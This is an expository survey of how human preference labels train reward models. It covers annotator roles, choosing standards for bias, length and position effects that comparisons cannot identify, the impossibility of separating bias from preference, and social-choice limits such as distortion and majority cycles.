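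Another defense accepts that some options can't be ranked. In the framework of the economists Bernheim and Rangel, one option counts as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. Thoma (2020) argues that this framework can withstand Sugden's criticism if its moral basis is rethought. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, proposes revised premises for welfare economics that are meant to remain valid given the behavioral findings. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden directly and points to limits in Sugden's alternative, which would judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

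A developer could adapt Bernheim and Rangel's idea by ranking A above B only if most people prefer A under every reasonable wording. In the invented example, the two wordings give different results, so A and B would stay unranked. But a reward model has to give each answer a number, so it must score one higher or score them equally. The developer must supply the missing ranking, even if only by choosing which wording raters see.

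### Three jobs an annotator might have

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what they want annotators' judgments for. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. Under the evidence model, annotators provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or a community's views. Under the authority model, annotators have the right to decide because they represent the public, much as a small legislature does. Annotation should be run differently under each model.

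| Annotators' role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy | Agreement with the designers' labels or with other annotators | Majority vote, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the answer is true, given what they know | Agreement among annotators | Majority vote is usually enough |
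| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the answer offensive | Neither kind of agreement, since people may really differ | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Whether the system should be allowed to give the answer | Neither kind of agreement | Needs a moral argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

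Majority voting on facts improves on a single annotator only if the typical annotator is right more than half the time. In the running example, only 40% of the pool picks the accurate answer A, so a vote makes a wrong label more likely.

InstructGPT is the clearest case of extension. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labeling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and favored applicants whose judgments matched their own, with a loose cutoff at 75% agreement. If the aim is to match the researchers' preferences, a contractor who prefers B when the researchers prefer A has made an error, and the researchers have no reason to defer to the contractor.

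Other teams gave annotators a different role. According to Coyne, Anthropic's researchers worked closer to the evidence model in 2022, when they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't screen them for agreement. Jury learning, a method also from 2022, fits the authority model because its users state which groups should decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

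Coyne argues that authority cannot consistently be combined with extension. A panel has authority only if it is independent, and a developer who removes members for disagreeing with the company destroys that independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different targets. They are compatible when the designers themselves want to get the facts right or follow the community, and the designers should then choose annotators who are good at that. Authority and evidence can go together. For example, people accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how the court selects jurors.

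Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. InstructGPT's contractors judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that they could have read this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Suppose half of a pool tries to follow company policy, and 10% of them choose B. The other half follow their own taste, and 80% of them choose B. Overall, B gets 45% of the votes, which gives a fitted gap of −0.20. The gap is −2.20 for the policy readers and +1.39 for the others, so the fitted value describes neither group.

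To avoid this, Coyne would split annotation into separate questions and run each under the model that suits it. The company can set the assistant's tone to its own taste, while a representative sample of people should judge what is offensive, and people with relevant knowledge should check a drug dose. The public should make a binding decision on whether the assistant takes sides in a political controversy. The developer then has several scores per answer and needs weights to combine them. Coyne acknowledges that choosing the weights raises the same question, since they could also come from the designers, from evidence or from a panel with authority.

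### Standards that depend on the system's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think developers already use standards of this kind but describe them badly. An annotator who compares two answers for helpfulness is judging how good each answer is as an example of its kind, rather than reporting what they personally want, just as a dog show judge can rank poodles without wanting to own one. The model's target is the standard, which it can learn from the labels.

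On this account, the right standard depends on the system's social role. A good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values, and it helps people make hard choices between very different options without pretending that one is clearly best. It also leaves people free to change their values, doesn't manipulate them, and won't help a user harm others. A tutor should correct the mistake in the running example, while an improvisation partner might do better to play along. The gap between the same two answers would then have opposite signs for the two roles, so a reward model that is unbiased for one role would be biased for the other.

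Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards. They give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes, so a simple vote count favors the model. But a standard that gives copyright holders a veto rules it out, even though the users' answers are the same.

Like Kazeev and Phan's floor of accuracy, a standard stated in words usually leaves the size of the gap unspecified, and the size matters in training. With the penalty strength $\beta$ set to 1, a gap of −1.10 multiplies the odds that the finished policy writes A instead of B by 3, and a gap of −2.20 multiplies them by 9. Designers who want to measure statistical bias against their standard must therefore choose numbers as well as an order. Otherwise they can only count how often the reward model gets the order wrong.

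### A stipulated standard for stereotypes

Counting wrong orders is roughly what *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* does. In one of its tests, a short context comes with a stereotypical continuation and an anti-stereotypical one, and the researchers stipulate that the second should score higher. As in Fein and colleagues' test of correctness, the standard doesn't come from the annotators. For each of 27 models, the test compares how often it obeys the rule with how often it breaks it:

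$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{\text{share of pairs in which the anti-stereotype scores higher}}{\text{share of the remaining pairs}}.$$

Once a standard is stated, errors are easy to locate. Skywork-8B, a widely used model, favored stereotypes about gender (log-odds of −0.56) and occupation (−0.32) and opposed those about religion (+0.42) and race (+0.29). These nearly canceled, so its overall log-odds of −0.04 looked almost perfectly balanced. Of the study's 16 purpose-built reward models, 12 clearly favored gender stereotypes and none clearly opposed them.

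Which model looks least biased also depends on the standard chosen. If the anti-stereotype should always win, higher log-odds are better, and InternLM2-7B, at +0.37, did best of the five models that the researchers studied closely. If an unbiased model should favor neither side, the target is zero, and InternLM2-7B was the most biased of the five. It also scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one 56% of the time, so a developer who used it to select answers might get fewer stereotypical answers but more irrelevant ones.

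Even the measured bias depends on how the researchers test for it. When they added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B's overall score changed from +0.37 to −0.22. On a different test, which swaps male and female pronouns in otherwise identical sentences, ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference, although it had the strongest leaning toward gender stereotypes of the five models. Both are reasonable tests of gender bias, and someone has to decide which one to use as the standard.

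### How much the labels still reveal

The claim that no settled preference lies behind the labels is too strong. In PluriHarms, most annotators had an average inconsistency ratio below 1, meaning their ratings of prompts within a theme were more alike than chance would produce. On the three pairs of equivalent prompts, 71% of repeated ratings were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think many comparisons, especially between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, reflect stable preferences.

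An unstable preference can also be a usable target. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of the contexts where someone might ask, Ghafouri and colleagues accept this as a weak preference that a developer could defensibly train on. The developer would have to specify which contexts count and how often each occurs, then sample from them accordingly. This only works if the variation comes from considerations that people might reasonably weigh differently. If it comes from which answer appeared on the left, the average reflects the screen layout as well as the annotator's preference.

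The need to choose a standard is therefore greatest where repeated questions get conflicting answers, which tends to happen on value-laden topics. A developer can find those topics with little extra labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items a second time, and giving different annotators different wordings of the same item. Where the answers are consistent, the developer can use the labels to set the standard. Where they conflict, the labels can still rule out some standards, such as one that nobody endorses under any wording.

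### Who may set the standard

Choosing a standard makes bias measurable, but doesn't settle who has the right to choose it. Coyne gives reasons for and against leaving the choice to the company. A company's reputation depends on how its product talks, and if it sets the standard itself, everyone knows whom to blame for the result. But this also lets a few unelected people decide matters that affect millions, so Coyne favors representative panels for high-impact questions. The worst arrangement is for a company to credit its standard to the public while screening annotators for agreement with its staff, because it keeps control but appears to pass on the responsibility.

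A panel doesn't remove the developer's influence either. In Coyne's account, annotators have authority only if the developer selects them at random and agrees to be bound by them. The developer also writes the questions and decides how to count the votes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect stakeholders to disagree less about principles than about how to rank every outcome. They suggest that when stakeholders can't agree and the system does little harm to outsiders, each group could have its own system with its own standard. In other cases, the researchers suggest following norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But what people would agree to is another idealized preference, and the imagined negotiation has no definite result until somebody specifies how it works.

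Ghafouri and colleagues extend their doubt about settled preferences to the written principles that some developers use as a standard in place of annotators' choices. People who have no firm view about which of two answers is better may also have none about a principle, and the wording of a public consultation could sway them just as easily.

A legitimate decision can still settle a question that had no answer beforehand. When a town council sets a speed limit of 30, people may call it unsafe or say the council had no right to set it, and they can measure how many drivers break it, but nobody calls it a biased estimate of the limit residents truly preferred. Similarly, if a developer adopts the rule that answers must correct factual mistakes, the fitted gap of +0.41 in favor of B is plainly wrong, and the developer can check whether retraining fixes it. Users may still object that nobody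 asked them about the rule, and held-out labels can't resolve that objection.

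## Whether comparisons can separate bias from preference

In the running example, the annotator pool favors answer B, which agrees with the user's factual mistake, by a reward gap of 0.41. A developer who only wants to match the annotators can use this gap as it is, but one who wants to correct their errors has to decide how much of it reflects their preferences and how much reflects error. If more labels could settle this, debiasing would be an ordinary estimation problem. Otherwise, the "debiased" reward depends on the developer's assumption about the errors people make.

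### Different wants, same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone is not enough to separate a person's biases from their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only $p(R)$. Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces the observed behavior.

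Their poker example is less contrived. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is very unlikely, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. She would call in either case, even though the two goals are opposites in this hand.

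A vote for B is ambiguous in the same way. The annotator may want an agreeable answer and know that its claim is false, or want an accurate answer and believe the claim. Watching people in more situations does not by itself resolve the ambiguity, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. When people see a fact-check, B's share of the votes falls to 25%, but this is still evidence about behavior. To call the earlier votes mistakes, the developer must also assume that the informed choice shows what people wanted all along.

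Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't separate bias from preference. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" needs only slightly more code than a description of the behavior itself, and no explanation that generates the behavior can be much shorter. It also takes almost no extra code to turn a sensible explanation into one where the person wants the opposite of $R$ and always acts against what they want, which predicts the same behavior.

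They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record which of our habits count as biases. This part is a conjecture, and the sensible explanation could turn out to be the shortest. Even then, its reversed version would be only a little longer, so simplicity would give only a weak reason to prefer the sensible one.

### Replies that appeal to shared assumptions

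In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong accepts most of the objection that people can read each other's preferences and often agree about them. Humans have similar mental equipment for guessing what others want, so their guesses tend to match, and the person they are guessing about often confirms them. But these guesses depend on assumptions that the behavior doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for these beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

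In Armstrong's example, a programmer trains a clickbait detector by collecting articles that people click on but wouldn't really want to read, then adjusting the detector until its results look right. The programmer's own judgment of what readers want enters at both steps, even though the work feels like debugging. Armstrong accepts this where people agree, but warns that such judgments vary between cultures and work poorly in unfamiliar situations. For the user's factual mistake, a shared preference seems safe to assume, since few people who ask a factual question want to stay wrong. It is much less safe to assume one for length, because some readers want the extra explanation.

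In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong's post about the result, one reader points out that someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has given evidence against the reversed explanation. Armstrong replies that obvious constraints like this one each remove some explanations but leave a great many. Adding enough of them to leave only the right explanation would amount to writing the answer by hand.

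Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn people's biases from their behavior using only modest assumptions. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that accounts for people underestimating how long tasks take will infer that the student wanted to finish. A program that attributes the behavior to impatience may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. The team tried to learn such biases from simulated agents that moved around a grid. Assuming that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks wasn't enough, because the same behavior could come from an agent that has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them. They then added one of two further assumptions: that the agent is close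 to optimal, or that the researchers know what it wants in some of the tasks. Learning the biases did better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

Economists face the same problem with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices alone don't determine their rewards, beliefs and patience, so researchers must assume some of these to infer the others. For instance, if researchers assume that a serving player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, they can infer the player's beliefs from the player's choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and errors together, but only after listing the possible errors, such as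 repeating an earlier move or planning just one step ahead.

A known error can even help reveal what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would avoid a hole regardless of which of two rewards they preferred, so their path doesn't show their preference. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the reward they prefer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume instead that a person's errors shrink with experience, and prove guarantees for some methods and impossibility results for others. That assumption fits annotators badly because they rarely find out which answer was right.

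### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose partly at random, and more so when two rewards are close. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited comparisons would reveal about the rewards an agent collects at each step if that assumption is exactly right. If people compare every possible stretch of behavior, including single steps, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen. If people compare only complete sequences, the data don't show how the reward is spread over the steps. For a chatbot, comparisons of finished answers therefore can't show which sentence earned the reward.

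Noisy choices reveal more about how much people value each answer than perfect choices do. Someone who always picks the better answer makes the same choices whether three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 200. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people choose one answer over another also shows the size of the gap in value between them. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that real people are unlikely to follow that form exactly.

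Their result also assumes the amount of noise is known. Suppose the probability of choosing B is $\sigma(\alpha \times \text{gap})$, where $\alpha$ measures how consistently annotators follow their preferences. If $\alpha$ is 1, B's 60% share implies a gap of 0.41. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the gap is 0.81. Doubling every reward and halving $\alpha$ changes no probability, so we can't tell from the labels whether annotators have strong preferences that they follow inconsistently or weak ones that they follow consistently, just as we can't infer a population's average utility from them.

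*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes how adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of people's choices when they compare clips of equal length. But if the task can end early, that constant affects whether finishing quickly or continuing gives more total reward.

Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every answer's score has no effect on the finished policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask whether all the rewards that fit the data would lead to the same behavior. Rewards that fit the data but weigh quality and length differently would lead to different behavior.

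### A length term that the data cannot estimate

A common way to debias scores is to add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model and then subtract its estimated effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons contain no information about how large that effect is. Their model gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$, shown first, to answer $b$:

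$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ its length, $c$ the judge's liking for length, and $\kappa$ the judge's liking for whichever answer comes first. Write $\Delta\theta$ for the difference in quality between the two answers and $\Delta x$ for the difference in length. Now pick any number $t$, add $t x$ to every answer's quality, and subtract $t$ from $c$. The quality difference grows by $t\,\Delta x$, the length effect shrinks by the same amount, and the total is unchanged:

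$$\big[\Delta\theta + t\,\Delta x\big] + (c - t)\,\Delta x = \Delta\theta + c\,\Delta x.$$

Every probability stays the same, so the data determine only the sum $\theta + cx$, up to an additive constant. Xu and colleagues call this sum apparent quality.

Suppose B has 300 words and A has 100, a difference of 2 when length is measured in hundreds of words. If we ignore position, each row below fits B's 60% share equally well.

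| Liking for length, $c$ | B's lead from length | Quality gap, B minus A | Predicted share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.60 | +1.01 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | +0.41 | 60% |
| 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.01 | 60% |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.59 | 60% |

B is much better than A, about as good, or worse, depending on the row. Comparing both with a third answer doesn't help, because that answer has its own quality score, which can be adjusted to offset any change in $c$.

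Position is different because the same answer can appear first or second. Suppose B wins 68% of the time when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.75 and 0.08. Their average, 0.42, is B's lead without any position effect, and half their difference, 0.34, is the position effect $\kappa$. Length can't be swapped this way because an answer has only one length. Comparisons can show that one annotator likes length more than another does, but not how much they should like it. Randomizing the order also keeps position effects out of the scores. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) found that a more flexible model of position bias typically moved scores by only 1% of their spread.

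To check the algebra on real judgments, Xu and colleagues collected 48 pools of answers, each with a complete set of comparisons by one of four language models. They fixed $c$ at a range of values, refitted everything else each time, and measured how well the fitted model explained the judgments. The fit was equally good at every value, with a difference of 0.0000 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of statistical evidence). This was true even for the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly shows that collecting more data does not change it.

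### Where the "debiased" score comes from

Statistical software will still return an estimate of $c$, because developers usually add a prior, a penalty that favors small values. With unlimited labels, the estimate in Xu and colleagues' model is

$$\hat c = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \tau^{-2}},$$

where $\phi$ is apparent quality, $N$ the number of answers, and $\lambda$ and $\tau^{-2}$ the strength of the penalties on quality and on $c$. The method blames length for whatever part of apparent quality rises and falls with it. In other words, it assumes that true quality and length are uncorrelated.

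With the paper's settings ($\lambda = 1$ and $\tau^{-2} = 0.1$), the estimate for our two answers is 0.19, and the correction removes 0.39 of B's 0.41 lead. If B had been the shorter answer, the method would have estimated a bias toward shorter answers and removed the same 0.39. Two answers are an extreme case because their length and apparent quality are always perfectly correlated. With many answers, the correction removes only the part of their differences that correlates with length.

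The assumption is sometimes right. Xu and colleagues built overviews of the Moon from true and false statements, and added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to half of them, regardless of accuracy. Five inexpensive language-model judges favored the padding. With the correction, the share of the five best overviews that the method identified rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people tended to rate longer summaries higher. There the correction lowered the share of top summaries that the method identified from 52% to 43%.

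Xu and colleagues ran simulations in which they could set the true correlation between quality and length. The benefit of correcting for length shrank as the correlation rose, and eventually the correction did harm. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on how strongly the judge favored longer answers and how many answers there were. They warn against using these figures as thresholds elsewhere. A developer would also need to know the true quality of the answers to calculate the correlation.

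All of these judges were language models, and people may like padding more or less than these models do. But the proof depends only on the formula, so it also applies to human choices that follow the formula. Xu and colleagues point out that specialists in educational and psychological testing have long known that once every item has its own free score, the effect of a fixed trait of the item can't be measured separately. A neural reward model with an added length term has the same problem if the network can compute an answer's length from its text, because the network's score can then absorb any share of the length effect.

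The effect of length can be estimated if different answers share a quality score. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes votes from a French website where people compare chatbots, and gives each chatbot a single score. Because the same chatbot writes both long and short answers, the votes can show how length affects its chances of winning. But this method assumes that a chatbot's long answers are no better than its short ones, apart from the effect of presentation.

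### A few trusted labels

As one remedy, Xu and colleagues propose collecting a small set of trusted comparisons, called anchors, from a stronger judge or from people. The developer applies the length correction only if the corrected scores agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. The team tested this rule on 60 pools, drawing 100 sets of anchors for each. With five anchors, the rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more, it never did, although 60 pools are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

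The rule is so cautious that it misses many cases where the correction would help. When length was irrelevant to quality, the rule applied the correction in 22% of trials with five anchors and 59% with forty. Forty anchors cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool, but a developer can reuse the decision for similar pools.

Trusted labels work because they add an outside reference point. If they come from the original annotators, they contain the same liking for length and the correction will tend to stay off, but it may switch on if they come from people who have seen a fact-check or from experts who value brevity. The earlier positions differ over which of these groups to use, and the labels themselves provide no basis for choosing.

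They can also lead a developer to blame the wrong feature. After a fact-check, the gap between B and A is −1.10, or 1.50 below the fitted gap. If length is the only bias in the model, it must account for the whole difference, which gives $c = 0.75$ per hundred words. But people changed their minds because they learned B's claim was false. Subtracting 0.75 for every hundred words would penalize long answers that contain no mistakes.

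### The same content at two lengths

The other remedy changes what the judge compares. If a developer presents the same content in a short and a long version, and both have the same quality $\theta$, quality cancels:

$$\text{log-odds that the long version wins} = c\,(x_{\text{long}} - x_{\text{short}}) + \kappa.$$

Showing the pair in both orders removes $\kappa$. If the 300-word version of B then beats a 100-word version 60% of the time, $c$ is about 0.20 per hundred words, and length alone would explain B's lead over A.

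Xu and colleagues' 48 pools contained such pairs, so they could analyze the same comparisons in two ways. Treating every version as a separate answer gave the flat result of 0.0000 nats. Giving both versions of a text the same quality score produced 10.8 nats of evidence about $c$ with 8 texts and 172.7 with 40.

The judgments were identical in both analyses, and the difference came from the rule that two versions of a text have equal quality. That rule is an assumption, although they describe it as restoring identification rather than adding one. It is reasonable for their empty clauses. But a longer answer usually adds an example, a caveat or a step in the reasoning, and a reader who finds it easier to follow would deny that the two versions are equally good. The method also assumes that extra length has the same effect on every answer.

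Other kinds of intervention have similar limits. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the outcomes, but may misperceive them. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the person notices 80% of its successes and mistakes 10% of its failures for successes. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 45% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two apart. An observer who makes the option fail many times in a row can detect confirmation bias, because an unbiased person gives up on the option while someone who mistakes failures for successes keeps choosing it. The same test can't detect the bias of someone who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly.

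Paired versions are most useful for comparing a reward model with its annotators. Suppose the annotators choose the long version 60% of the time, while the reward model gives it a 75% chance of winning. In log-odds, the model's preference for the long version is 1.10 and the annotators' is 0.41, so the model overrates length by 0.69 relative to them, whether or not their preference is a mistake. To call the remaining 0.41 a bias as well, the developer needs some standard other than the annotators' choices.

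## Whether a population has a single reward to estimate

Suppose new users grow to 61% of the user base in the running example. They choose answer B, which agrees with the user's mistake, 70% of the time, and experienced users choose it 20% of the time. B then wins 0.61 × 70% + 0.39 × 20% = 50.5% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them puts B ahead by 0.02. But if each person's own reward gap equals the log-odds of their group, the average gap is

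$$0.61 \times 0.847 - 0.39 \times 1.386 = -0.02,$$

which puts A ahead. There is no sampling error here, and neither calculation treats anyone's choice as a mistake. The winner depends on whether we average people's choices and then convert the result to a reward, or convert first and average afterwards.

### Pooled votes and average utility

More labels can't settle which answer has the higher average utility, just as they couldn't measure the effect of length. Halpern and colleagues give the general reason. Pooled comparisons reveal only the population average of $F(\text{gap})$, where the link function $F$ turns a person's reward gap into their probability of choosing B. Unless $F$ is a straight line, two populations can cast the same votes and still differ in average utility, even when there are only two answers. Three invented populations show this for the Bradley-Terry model:

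| Population | Votes for B | Average gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| 20% choose B nine times in ten, 80% choose it four times in ten | 50% | +0.12 |
| 20% choose B one time in ten, 80% choose it six times in ten | 50% | −0.12 |

The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so a strong preference moves the vote less than in proportion to its strength. In the second row, the minority's gap is more than five times the majority's (2.20 against 0.41), but it moves a person's chance of choosing B only four times as far from an even split.

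### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The figure of −0.02 also assumes that both groups follow their preferences equally consistently. From choices we can infer only the product of a person's utility gap and their consistency, $\alpha$. If experienced users are twice as consistent as new users, their gap of 1.386 in log-odds reflects a utility gap of only 0.693. The average becomes 0.517 − 0.270 = +0.25, and B is ahead again. We could not determine which assumption is right from comparisons between A and B.

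Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons between people mean anything. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem uses only rankings instead. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists its conditions. A rule must accept any set of individual rankings and return a complete, transitive ranking. It must put A above B if everyone does, and it must order A and B using only people's preferences between those two. With three or more options, the only rule that meets all these conditions is dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. Borda count, the rule implicit in standard reward training, violates the last condition because an answer's score depends on which other answers it is compared with.

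Harsanyi, who accepted comparisons of utility between people, proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all rank gambles consistently, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. Such a sum would suit a reward model because it gives each answer a single number. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and setting them requires comparing utilities between people, which can't be done from their choices alone.

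Theorists who study reward models usually stipulate how different people's utilities compare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that everyone is equally consistent in their choices. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each person by a list of weights on an answer's features and scales every list to the same length. Under that convention, someone with little at stake has as much influence on the average as someone whose health depends on the answer.

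### How much welfare a rule can lose

A rule that can't find the answer with the highest average utility might still come close. Distortion measures how far it can miss:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case over populations of } \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the rule}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means the rule always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 3 means it can end up with a third of the achievable utility. The ratio is meaningful only if we fix what counts as zero utility, which is one reason for the 0-to-1 scale.

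In Gölz and colleagues' model, a person with utilities $u$ and $v$ for two answers picks the first with probability $\sigma(\alpha(u-v))$, where $\alpha$ is the paper's $\beta$. Since utilities differ by at most 1, $\alpha$ is the largest reward gap anyone can have. When $\alpha$ is small, choices are noisy, but $\sigma$ is nearly linear over the range of possible gaps, so vote shares track average utility well. When $\alpha$ is large, people almost always pick the answer they like better, so their choices give little information about how much better they like it.

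If each person gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\alpha}}{1-e^{-\alpha}},$$

even with unlimited people. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5, and 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer wins 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8% ≈ 50% of its comparisons, and the others split evenly among themselves, so every comparison looks like a coin flip. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but a rule that sees only the votes has to guess. With many answers it will almost always miss, and it loses a factor of 2.5.

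Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower bound. It doesn't fit a reward. It trains a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. The proof bounds the logistic curve with straight lines. For utilities between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\alpha(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \alpha\left(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\alpha)-\tfrac12}{\alpha},$$

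where ¼ is the slope of the curve at its steepest point and $\ell$ its average slope between 0 and $\alpha$. Let $u$ be a person's utility from the Nash policy's answer and $v$ their utility from the best policy's answer, and average both sides over people and answers. The left side can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. So the best policy's average utility is at most $\tfrac14/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, and $\tfrac14/\ell$ is the lower bound above.

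Bradley-Terry training has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the optimal value:

| $\alpha$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion (Nash learning) | Upper bound for Bradley-Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
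| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $\alpha$, the true worst case lies between about $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2/4$.

The penalty can make the outcome much worse, because it may keep the policy away from the answers that dominated the training comparisons. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 and there are three answers. For 97% of people, *c* is worth 1, *a* is worth 0.2 and *b* is worth 0. The other 3% value *b* at 1 and the rest at 0. If *c* makes up 99% of the answers sampled for labeling, the rewards of *a* and *b* depend mostly on how often they beat *c*. Because *b* beats *c* 3.6% of the time and *a* does so only 3.2% of the time, *b* gets the higher reward. A policy that hardly ever writes *c* then moves toward *b*, whose average utility is 0.03, instead of *a*, whose average utility is 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with $\alpha$, while Nash learning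 keeps its guarantee.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. If the two distributions match and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion of standard training grows only in proportion to $\alpha$, as it does for Nash learning. Developers can often make the distributions match by collecting labels on the starting model's own answers, so the exponential result is mainly a concern when they reuse old preference data.

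### Majority cycles

If a developer follows majority preferences instead of average utility, those preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three equal groups of users rank a brief, a thorough and a reassuring answer to a health question from best to worst. The first group ranks them brief, thorough, reassuring; the second ranks them thorough, reassuring, brief; and the third ranks them reassuring, brief, thorough. Two thirds of users then prefer brief to thorough, two thirds prefer thorough to reassuring, and two thirds prefer reassuring to brief.

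No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that whether this causes errors in a reward model depends on how finely the model distinguishes answers. A model that represents the brief and reassuring answers identically avoids the problem, because on average those two answers split the vote evenly with the thorough one. A model that distinguishes all three must misrepresent at least one comparison. In tests on real preference data, including people's rankings of sushi, Dong and colleagues often found the best overall fit at an intermediate level of detail. Finer detail lost less information but exposed more votes that no set of scores could fit.

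The best-fitting scores for the health-question cycle are all equal, so training on them does not change the policy. If the starting model writes the brief answer 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the trained model will do the same, although users would prefer the reassuring answer to its output 64% of the time.

The usual solution is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the answers that no other distribution beats in more than half of comparisons. Here it gives each answer a probability of one third. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks that answer. Nash learning applies the same idea to whole policies.

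A maximal lottery is a definite target that can be learned from comparisons, but it isn't a reward. It specifies how often the policy should give each answer and provides no true score for a reward model to match. A policy that follows it may also give two people different answers to the same question by chance, which is easier to accept for a poem than for a drug dose.

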